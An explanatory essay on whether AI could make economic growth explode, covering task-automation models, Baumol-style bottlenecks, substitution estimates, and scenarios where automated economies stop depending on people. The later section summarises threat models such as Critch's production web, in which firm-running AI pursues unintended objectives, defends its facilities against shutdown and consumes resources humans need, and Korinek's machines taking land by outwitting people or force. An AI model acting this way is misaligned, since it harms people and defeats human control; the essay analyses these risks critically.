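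The planner also divides compute between training AI systems and running them. Training a larger system widens the range of tasks that machines can do. Beyond a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of tasks, until machines can do all of them. Running the system supplies the labour, which *GATE* measures in digital workers. If a task needs a certain amount of computing per second to match one person, ten times as much computing provides ten digital workers.

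Some features of the model slow this process down. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that people still do hold back output. Research on hardware and software has diminishing returns and eventually meets physical limits. Expanding quickly also costs more. For ordinary capital, the extra cost is

extra cost per unit = a × growth rate of the capital stock / 2

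where a is a number of years. If a were 2, an economy adding 10 percent a year to its capital would pay 10 percent extra for it, and one trying to double its capital in a year would pay twice the normal price.

In GATE, output funds research on hardware and software, which makes effective compute cheaper, but machines don't do the research and all other technology stays constant. Adding AI-driven research in the wider economy would often have produced a singularity, and a planner can't sensibly weigh consumption today against infinite consumption later. GATE therefore models a strong capital loop but only part of the research loop. Its growth tends to level off after full automation, whereas under the explosion condition it would keep accelerating.

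Even so, growth in GATE is extremely fast. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings it can exceed 20 percent a year once machines can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

High growth at 30 percent automation is consistent with bottlenecks because it comes mostly from the speed of the change. At GATE's default elasticity, automating 30 percent of tasks allows the total amount of labour, human and digital, to rise about 2.5-fold if displaced workers move to other tasks. Spread over five years, that is about 20 percent a year. This source of growth would stop if automation then stopped. At 70 percent automation, the possible rise is about 21-fold, so the later stages add far more than the early ones.

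The planner spends heavily to reach those stages. Potlogea and Ho put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that could go to AI after full automation. Even a huge investment would therefore pay for itself if it brought full automation forward, though the returns would come years after the spending. Epoch AI says results like this are unrealistic and advises against reading the model's output as precise forecasts.

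The default settings also give world growth of 23 percent in 2027. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, treated that figure with open disbelief. Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely, and they added three frictions to test whether growth would still accelerate.

In the version with all three, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stall at 30 percent of tasks, and workers whose tasks are automated never move to other tasks. When machines can do 40 percent of tasks, growth still reaches 12 percent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. It passes 30 percent around full automation.

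With only the first two frictions, initial AI investment falls from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than investors were actually spending. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good evidence that the model leaves out something important. They acknowledge that investors may see flaws in the model, and they suggest other causes for the gap, such as expected regulation, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism.

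GATE's omission of physical work is serious, because its digital workers do every kind of task without robots. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, was more concerned about its fixed elasticity of substitution. An AI system that starts out doing routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, so how much people and machines depend on each other would change just when it mattered most. Golub also asked for a fuller treatment of new tasks for people, which GATE leaves out. He doubted that the economy accumulates digital workers, since it builds up software and hardware that anyone can switch on or off as needed.

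AI researchers have tended to object that GATE is too slow. It can't produce a rapid feedback loop in software alone, because software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent. 80,000 Hours therefore classes it among "slower" scenarios, in which the change takes 5 to 20 years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed the model, thought it improved on earlier ones in how it represents the investment of automation revenue in new chip factories.

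All of GATE's results assume that machines can do any task once they have enough compute. The add-on for investor uncertainty keeps this assumption. Investors may fear that automation will stall at 30 percent, but it never does, and they learn they were wrong as machines pass that point. So none of the three frictions covers the case that stops the explosion in Davidson and colleagues' model, where people always have to do some essential tasks.

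## The view that bottlenecks would keep growth slow

Growth could stay slow even if machines eventually did every task, because the last essential tasks may take many decades to automate. Economists who expect this often agree that AI will keep improving quickly, but they doubt that fast progress at some tasks will raise growth much when the economy needs all of them.

### Why fast progress counts for less and less

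The economist William Baumol described the basic mechanism, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, but a factory worker now produces far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and so do teaching, nursing and haircuts.

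Uneven productivity growth slows the economy if people keep buying the services that become relatively expensive. Suppose they spend half their money on goods that machines make and half on care that people provide, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Productivity rises by 10 percent a year in goods and not at all in care. At first the economy grows by 5 percent a year, because half of all spending goes to goods. After 24 years, goods cost a tenth as much relative to care. People buy more of them, but not ten times as many, so goods receive only 24 percent of spending and growth is down to 2.4 percent. After 48 years, the share is 9 percent and growth is 0.9 percent, even though productivity in goods is still rising by 10 percent a year.

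The history of computers fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment has shrunk. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. The price of computing power fell faster than firms increased their use of it, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1. These figures come from a statistical release of December 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

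Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* why the enormous growth in the number of transistors hasn't made people millions of times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

Michael Kremer, who also built the population model described earlier, proposed an older version of this idea. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In slides from February 2026, Jones adds as examples the supply chains that broke down during the Covid-19 pandemic and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that chip factories depend on.

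A single job can have weak links too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Jones (2026), in slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise wages, since the remaining quarter becomes more valuable. If machines take over the whole job, as he expects for Uber drivers, wages fall.

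### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They use the task view of production and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They chose this low value partly because most published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1.

A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At the moment of the switch, the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti guess that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix.

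Productivity growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × machines' lead

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from general sources of productivity, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2 percent a year, and an average of 35 percent of income went to capital. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the machines' lead was at least 3.6 points. Weighted by capital's share of income, that lead added about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth, which leaves baseline growth of about minus 0.1 percent a year.

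They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already had, but Baumol's cost disease would have set in. By 2023 capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth. Stopping new automation in 1950 would have removed 87 percent of later TFP growth. Stopping it in 1987 would have removed 20 percent of growth in computer manufacturing and half or more in retail, software and motor vehicles.

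The model also explains why, under standard assumptions, American capital seems to have become about 1 percent less effective each year since 1950, although machines have plainly improved. Jones and Tonetti attribute the apparent decline to firms spreading their capital across more and more tasks, which leaves less for each.

The automation dates are the weakest part of the exercise. No statistical office records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the dates. For each industry, it listed at least 100 essential tasks and estimated how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By its estimates, the automation share in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

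Jones and Tonetti call this measurement heroic. If the true rate were half as high, the estimated lead of machines would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1. They don't estimate the effect of freezing automation in that case, but a lead of 0.1 points could explain at most about 0.04 of the 1.2 points of yearly TFP growth.

They also assume that the tasks machines took over used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

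The loss from freezing automation also depends on the elasticity. It would be 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 percent at 0.5, and the higher figure means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. That figure was the main result in *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides Jones and Tonetti (2026) presented in January. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a talk the pair gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half. Growth plausibly depended on machines taking over new tasks, but the 87 percent isn't a firm estimate.

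### What infinitely productive machines would add

Weak links also limit what AI could add if it were perfect at some tasks and unable to do the others. Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while nothing else changes. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

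Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs is 0.5, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, making the economy about 2 percent richer.

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labour's two-thirds share of income, or a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, the exponent is about 0.43, and output rises by 19 percent (they report 18). The table gives the multiples for other elasticities and for a case in which machines become infinitely productive at all but 5 percent of tasks.

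| Elasticity | Software | Cognitive work | All but 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, output would be infinite in every column. The middle row follows Amdahl's law, a 1960s rule for how much parallel processors can speed up a computation. As *AI's most important number has never been measured* explains, if a quarter of the work can't go any faster, the whole job can go at most four times as fast.

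The 19 percent is an estimate of only the immediate effect. The formula holds every other input fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing after machines replace them. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent. If the economy then invested enough to restore its usual ratio of capital to output, output would reach about 2.7 times its starting level. Workers do move in Davidson and colleagues' model, which is partly why the limits there were so much higher.

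An accountant may not make a good electrician, so the full gain is unlikely. Even a 2.7-fold rise would happen only once. After that, growth would depend on how fast people improved at the remaining tasks, or how fast machines took those over too.

### Two simulated futures

To study that process, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. As machines improve, they take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore the research budget. The model thus includes both the capital loop and the research loop. Ideas also get harder to find. The returns to research are one third, almost the same as the value Davidson and colleagues use for research outside computing.

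In one simulated future, automation continues as it has across American private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

| | History continues | Whole economy automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Above 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
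| Income per person | 13 percent above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless people keep some essential tasks for good |

The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the American trend, so the intervals between its dates are more credible than the dates themselves. If all machines began to improve as computers have, growth would reach 10 percent about two decades later, and the singularity would come about two decades after that.

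Each future has three versions. In the baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the second, machines eventually take over every task, and in the third, people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks. In the future where historical trends continue, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years, so people living through that period couldn't tell from growth figures whether a singularity was coming.

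If people keep some tasks permanently, growth eventually settles near 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night may stay human work for several decades at least. Capital's share of income falls to zero in this version, so almost all income goes to the people who do such work. In Restrepo's model, where compute takes over at least part of every task that growth depends on, labour's share goes to zero instead.

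### When the loop overtakes the weak links

Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on what Jones and Tonetti call dynamic increasing returns. Suppose output rises by 1 percent. Research spending rises with it, the new ideas improve machines and people, and output rises again. Their measure, Φ, is the size of that second increase in percent:

Φ = returns to research × (effect of ideas on people + s / (1 − s) × effect of ideas on machines)

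Here s is capital's share of income, which settles at about 36 percent, so s / (1 − s) is about 0.57. As in Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition, dividing by labour's share counts the extra capital that a richer economy builds. If history continues, a 1 percent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 percent better at their tasks and machines 4.13 percent better. This gives

Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

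Because Φ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the loop can't sustain growth on its own. In the simulation, the population grows by 1 percent a year, and the loop multiplies this into long-run income growth of Φ / (1 − Φ) percent, or 19 percent a year. The economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075. If the population stopped growing, income growth would eventually fade away.

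In the computer-industry future, a 1 percent increase in ideas makes machines almost 10 percent better. Φ is then 2.06, so each round is about twice as large as the last, and income becomes infinite. The first section's formula for the time left, with e at 1.06 and a starting growth rate of 4.2 percent, puts the singularity 23 years away. The full simulation takes about 40 years because machines first have to take over most of the remaining weak links.

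A value of 0.95 is so close to 1 that small errors matter. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ roughly equals

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

where the automation rate is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. ChatGPT's estimate for private business was 1.7 percent, and anything above 1.75 would push Φ past 1. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's, Φ would be 0.57 and growth would eventually slow to about 1.3 percent a year. ChatGPT's dates therefore determine whether the model leads to a singularity as well as how much past growth came from automation.

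In January, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5, which gave a Φ of 1.40 and a rough estimate that income would become infinite in 178 years. Their March draft used 0.3, and its baseline no longer included a singularity. The forecast for 2060 changed much less, from 19 percent above trend to 13 percent.

Jones's slides from May put growth in the fast simulation at 13 percent, up from 9.6 percent in the March draft. The slides call this simulation "Moore's Law everywhere", after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The revisions have reversed the long-run result of the slow simulation, but in every version growth takes decades to speed up noticeably.

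Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he considers faster growth distinctly possible. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on his essay, nevertheless presents it as a case for modest effects in the medium term. Jones also sets out a more pessimistic reading of history. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet did not speed up America's steady growth but may have kept it from slowing, and AI could do the same.

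Jones adds that, because of weak links, the harms of AI may arrive sooner than its benefits. Machines have to strengthen nearly every link in the chain to raise output a lot, while someone using AI to attack the financial system needs to break only one.

### Replies from those who expect faster growth

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responds to the January version and suggests that the model leaves out several things, including that inventors would focus on the bottlenecks. In the model, each new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task, but in a real economy, the tasks that hold back output are expensive, so whoever automates them stands to make the most money.

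That incentive isn't new, however. Care and teaching have been getting more expensive for generations, and the historical rate of automation already includes whatever inventors achieved in response. The reply changes the forecast only if AI makes bottleneck tasks easier to automate than before or greatly increases the rewards for automating them.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model. The number of digital workers would grow with investment in AI and make up for the slow growth of the human workforce. Machines in the model can already replace people perfectly at any task they are good enough to do, but they take over tasks in order, from those that suit machines best to those that suit them least. Digital workers would make a large difference if a single system could learn most of the remaining tasks at about the same time.

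The model has the same limitation in research because it has one stock of ideas for the whole economy. AI that improves AI therefore cannot advance faster than other technologies, although it can in Davidson and colleagues' model.

Coey also notes that parameters estimated from past decades may not hold. For example, if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, ideas may not get harder to find as quickly. In the slow simulation, raising the returns to research from 0.33 to 0.36 would push Φ past 1. But with Φ only just above 1, the formula for the time left would put the singularity more than a thousand years away. Even returns of 0.5 would put it more than a century away. To change the outlook for the next few decades, AI would have to change the research process a great deal or speed up automation directly.

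Coey also questions the assumption that people and machines never work on a task together. In the model, better computers don't make people better at the tasks they perform. If AI helped nurses and electricians get better at their work by 2 percent a year instead of 0.5, the economy would keep growing by about 2 percent a year even if those tasks were never automated.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about dates. A later draft of their paper uses an elasticity of 0.2, and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in its fastest case. In a July 2026 post on that draft, the blogger expects at least 30 percent by then. He argues that AI became general enough to break with past trends about a decade ago, but that the effects are too recent to appear in data that end between 2017 and 2023. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by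 about 2030. Growth would still have weak links after that, but they would be things like energy supply rather than human labour.

If he is right about robots, the elasticity between tasks would matter little, because machines would be improving at all of them. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines do every task. The least certain claim in the post is that AI will improve at physical work as quickly as it has on tests of cognitive work.

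### Smaller estimates for the next decade

Other economists ignore these feedback loops and estimate only what AI will save over the next ten years. In his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects tasks worth 5 percent of GDP within ten years and makes them 15 percent cheaper, productivity will be 0.75 percent higher by the end of that period, a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu's own estimate is also below 0.1 percentage points a year.

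They also report a reply from the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, which questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year, more than half the average rate of TFP growth since 1950. Estimates can differ this much because they multiply the number of tasks affected by the savings on those tasks, so disagreements about the two compound. If AI affected tasks worth 20 percent of GDP and made them 35 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 7 percent over a decade, or about 0.7 points a year.

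In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, income in 2060 is 13 percent above trend, which amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year from 2020. This isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's gain, because the trend already includes the gains from ordinary automation. Acemoglu's gain could be part of that trend, with AI replacing earlier technologies as a source of its 2 percent growth.

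The multiplication works well for small changes over a short period. It leaves out research by machines and the reinvestment of what they produce, so a low result is evidence about growth over the next ten years but not about the effect of these feedback loops. Even on the first section's hundred-year path to a singularity, growth in the first decade averaged only about 0.1 percentage points above its starting rate, roughly the size of Acemoglu's estimate.

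## The view that a self-feeding economy would stop depending on people

Growth figures include everything an economy produces, whether people consume it or use it to build more factories. The fully automated economy described earlier grows by about 3 percent a year when people invest a quarter of its output. If they invested all of it, the economy would grow by 28 percent a year, but nobody would consume anything.

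No economy could stop depending on people today, because workers have to eat and investors want a return they can spend. Full automation would remove the need to feed workers, and competition might reduce the payments to investors, because a firm that reinvests everything grows faster than an equally productive firm that pays its owners. As such firms spread, more of their customers would be other firms, until most production served only further production. Each step could be legal and profitable, and no AI system would have to seize power.

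One could call this a secular singularity, meaning a runaway process driven by ordinary market forces, after which what people want no longer directs the economy. The phrase isn't an established term, and web searches found no author who uses it, but the idea goes back at least to the 1990s.

### Capital with a direction of its own

In his experimental essay *Meltdown*, first performed in 1994, the British philosopher Nick Land describes a planet "captured by a technocapital singularity". In his account, trade pays for better machines, which speed up trade. Markets eventually produce intelligence, and governments try to regain control but fail.

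People matter to this process as workers and consumers, but Land regards that as an early stage. He writes that capital keeps human characteristics only while it is underdeveloped. He thinks even the owners of capital don't direct it, because they benefit only as long as they put profit first, which leaves their other wishes little influence.

Land describes capital as a teleonomy, a process that looks purposeful although nobody planned it. Evolution is the usual example, since it produced wings suited to flight without a designer. His later essay *Teleoplexy* is plainer about the economics. It uses "acceleration" to mean the pattern of capital accumulation over time, as people divert resources from immediate consumption into better means of production.

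Economists would recognise this as the capital loop with improving technology added. Land also asserts that the process stops serving human purposes as it speeds up. But in growth models, people save so that they or their heirs can consume more later, and Land doesn't show why that consumption would never come.

He also lists dates at which the process crosses thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948 and so on up to 2011. Each interval is half as long as the one before, so the dates converge on 2012, as they would in a finite-time singularity. Land offers no measurements to support the dates, and 2012 passed without a singularity. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on his idea of capital, grants that he follows real tendencies in capitalism but finds contradictions in his work that give reason to doubt the break between capital and human beings.

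### Firms that trade only with one another

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the blogger Scott Alexander, draws on Land and imagines an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. Then software designs the batteries, robots make them, and another program runs the company, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between factories. The company may still be growing, but it no longer benefits anyone.

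In the simplest case, two firms need only each other as customers. A mining firm uses robots to produce steel, which it sells to a firm that builds more mining robots. If a robot produces three tonnes of steel before it wears out, and building a new one takes two tonnes, the number of robots can grow by half each generation without either firm selling anything to people.

Alexander doubts that such loops would arise except by accident. The first companies sold to people, and later companies sold to earlier ones, so every chain of sales should end with something a person wants. Nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. He also expects people to be the ultimate shareholders, though he isn't sure.

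A long chain of firms might still drift from its original purpose. If each of a hundred layers supplied 97 percent of what the next layer wanted, only about 5 percent of that purpose would remain at the far end. But this assumes that nothing corrects the errors. A firm that supplies the wrong thing usually loses customers, which corrects some of the drift at every layer. Alexander thinks the future probably won't look like his essay, because he expects superintelligent AI to emerge from a laboratory before an economy could form around it.

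The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It starts with software that helps managers run their firms. Soon the software does most of the managing, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without firms outside it. One company develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired their workers with generous packages and replaced them with software and robots.

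People are doing well at this stage, because the web's firms sell them goods very cheaply, but they are losing track of the web. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people or merely appease them. Courts are little help, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and prices are low. By the time people agree that the web is dangerous, they depend on its facilities too much to shut them down, and the facilities are well defended. The firms then gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

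Critch also varies the order of events. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. Firms then move to countries with looser rules, which boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Correcting a single company might therefore make no difference.

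The restaurant is an analogy, and the production web is a story with no estimate of how strong the pressure would be. Besides competition, the story also depends on each company pursuing whatever objective its software learned during training, which may not be what its owners want. A company whose software served its owners faithfully could automate and compete just as fully and still give them the proceeds. Even then, competition might loosen the owners' control, because a board that reviews every large decision could lose business to a rival whose board doesn't. Each board might give up its reviews even though it would prefer that all boards kept theirs.

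### Why firms might stop paying their owners

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, leaves faulty software out of the story. In his thought experiment, engineers have learned how to give AI the goals they intend, governments hardly restrain markets, and technology is close to its limits. Firms grow mainly out of the earnings they keep:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

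Firms that reinvest more of their earnings grow faster and come to dominate the economy, regardless of what anyone intends. Suppose two firms of equal size each earn 20 percent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays 5 percentage points to its owners and grows by 15 percent. After 50 years, the first firm is more than eight times as large as the second.

Pueyo expects this selection to push wages down to the minimum needed to survive, or to zero if machines do all the work. Firms with no real owners, or owned only by other firms, would outcompete the rest, so payments to households would disappear too. Demand would then consist almost entirely of investment by firms, which he says would serve no purpose.

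However, selection might be too weak to produce this result. If the second firm paid its owners 0.1 points instead of 5, the first would be only 4 percent larger after 50 years. Supporting people also takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. If they consume three quarters of output today, the same consumption would take less than 0.1 percent in an economy a thousand times as large.

Pueyo disputes a similar reassurance from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that even a tiny share of an astronomically rich economy would be a fortune. If most growth is in online services while food remains scarce and other uses compete for farmland, food prices could rise faster than people's incomes. A tiny share of an enormous economy might then buy very little.

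O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, build on Pueyo's warning by arguing that developing AI in an economy devoted to growth would mean training it to pursue growth, possibly to the point of sacrificing humanity. But they don't show how a goal of the economy would become a goal of the software. Pueyo's argument doesn't need that step, because selection among firms would work even if no machine valued growth.

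### Machines that compete with people for land

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, built a formal model in which the danger comes from scarce resources. He treats people and machines as the same kind of economic agent. Both supply work, use resources to maintain themselves, and multiply when they get more than they need. He argues in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that the food people consume and the electricity machines consume serve the same economic function.

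The simplest version has a single good, which feeds people and maintains machines:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output, and T is land, energy or anything else in fixed supply. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. The exponent α is now the share of income that goes to the owners of land. Each person needs s_h units of the good to live, and each machine needs s_m units of upkeep.

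It follows from these equations that machines can get by on lower pay than people if they do more work per unit of upkeep:

A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

The machines then multiply until the pay for a given amount of work is too low to feed a person. People survive only if they have other income, which in this economy means rent from land.

For example, suppose landowners receive half of all income, and 100 people on 100 units of land produce 100 units of output, just enough to live on. Then machines arrive that do the same work as a person for a quarter of the upkeep. The table shows where the populations of people and machines settle.

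| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | What a person can earn by working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| People | 133 | 267 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Half each | 93 | 872 | 311 | 0.16 |
| Machines | 0 | 1,600 | 400 | 0.13 |

People who own all the land gain from the machines because the land can support a third more people. If machines owned all the land, they would not need people, and output would be highest. Korinek concludes that an economy doesn't need people to provide demand, since machines can use everything they produce to maintain themselves and build more machines.

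Machines would first have to get the land. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggests that they might start out with some property, or accumulate it because they are more productive and more patient than people. They might also take resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. None of this requires consciousness. Computer viruses, for instance, already take resources without permission.

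Korinek argues that if machines keep improving, human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: machines never acquire property rights, the land and other scarce resources that people need are of no value to machines, or machines depend on some product that only human work can provide.

In the single-good example, a weaker safeguard, keeping some of the land, would be enough for the human population to survive. If the machines' upkeep fell by another nine tenths, people who kept half the land would number about 765, even though a person could earn less than 0.02 units by working. Landless people would starve while landowners flourished, but the population as a whole is in danger only if people keep losing land to machines. Restrepo's argument that workers can't end up worse off than they would be without AI doesn't protect the landless, because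 they need land to go on producing as before. On the separate question of control, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owning capital wouldn't keep people in charge by default.

Korinek's model shows what would follow if machines competed for resources as independent agents, but it doesn't show that they would. He suggests that large technology companies may be early examples, because they absorb more and more resources while their shareholders have little control, but this is only an analogy. Korinek also assumes that people multiply whenever they have more than they need, which is no longer true in rich countries. The danger, however, depends only on people dying out when they can't afford to live.

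### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might also lose influence while keeping their property, if institutions stopped needing them. Economies have served people partly because firms needed workers and customers. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, so rulers had a reason to listen to them. Cultures spread through people, so ideas that destroyed the people who held them tended to disappear. If AI did the work, staffed the offices and armies, and produced much of the culture, all these pressures would weaken.

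Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to regain it in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated firms has a reason to resist voters who want to tax or regulate them. The firms can also pay for media that change what voters want. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does what its users ask.

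This argument rests on history rather than a model. The part about governments has an analogy in oil states, where rulers who live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many give them little say. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Much depends on how far institutions serve people out of need rather than out of law, habit or sympathy, and nobody has measured that. States already support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, but pensioners can vote and have relatives who work.

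### A rich society with nobody to enjoy it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the extreme case, a society with astonishing technology and enormous output but no conscious beings. He compared it to a Disneyland without children. Competition could lead there if consciousness added nothing to productivity, because firms would then have no reason to preserve it. Whether machines can do all complex work without being conscious is an open question, and economics can't settle it. In Korinek's model, conscious and unconscious machines behave the same way.

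Some people don't regard the end of human control, or even of humanity, as a loss. Land writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and treats people as a drag on capital. *A Spectre Haunts the Planet*, a critical essay from Verso Books, says he celebrates this outcome. It contrasts him with the investor Marc Andreessen, who cites Land as a source but expects something close to utopia. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed a future in which machines replace people because he thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. His reason would be much weaker if the machines felt nothing, but Land's enthusiasm doesn't seem to depend on anyone being there to benefit.

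## Can machines take over every essential task?

In a weak-link economy, growth can't explode if people permanently keep even a small share of the essential tasks, but the economy can still grow a great deal. The table shows how much work people and machines could do together, as a multiple of what people could do alone. It assumes that machines do unlimited amounts of every other task and that all workers move to the tasks people keep.

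| Share of tasks that people keep | Elasticity between tasks 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 percent | 22 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 percent | 460 | 10,000 | 100 million |

A better estimate of the elasticity would help show how high the limit is, but whether a limit exists depends on whether people still do any essential tasks.

### How economists estimate substitution

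Most studies estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from how firms respond when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. When wages rise this way, capital's share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, because in that case the extra machines firms buy don't make up for the higher cost of workers.

Most estimates are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues' review of published estimates, which arrives at 0.3, and Young's (2025) study of American industries, which finds 0.4 to 0.5. In 2021 Oberfield and Raval built up an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 from individual plants, combining how readily each plant replaces workers with how customers shift spending between plants.

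Some economists have estimated an elasticity above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman got 1.25 by comparing changes in the price of capital across countries, and Thomas Piketty got 1.3 to 1.6. Oberfield and Raval point out that neither estimate controls for biased technical change, meaning technology that raises the productivity of capital and labour at different rates. If firms automate more tasks while machines are getting cheaper, capital's share of income may rise because of the automation. Attributing the whole rise to cheaper machines would then overestimate the elasticity. Studies of American data that allow for this bias found elasticities of 0.5 to 0.9.

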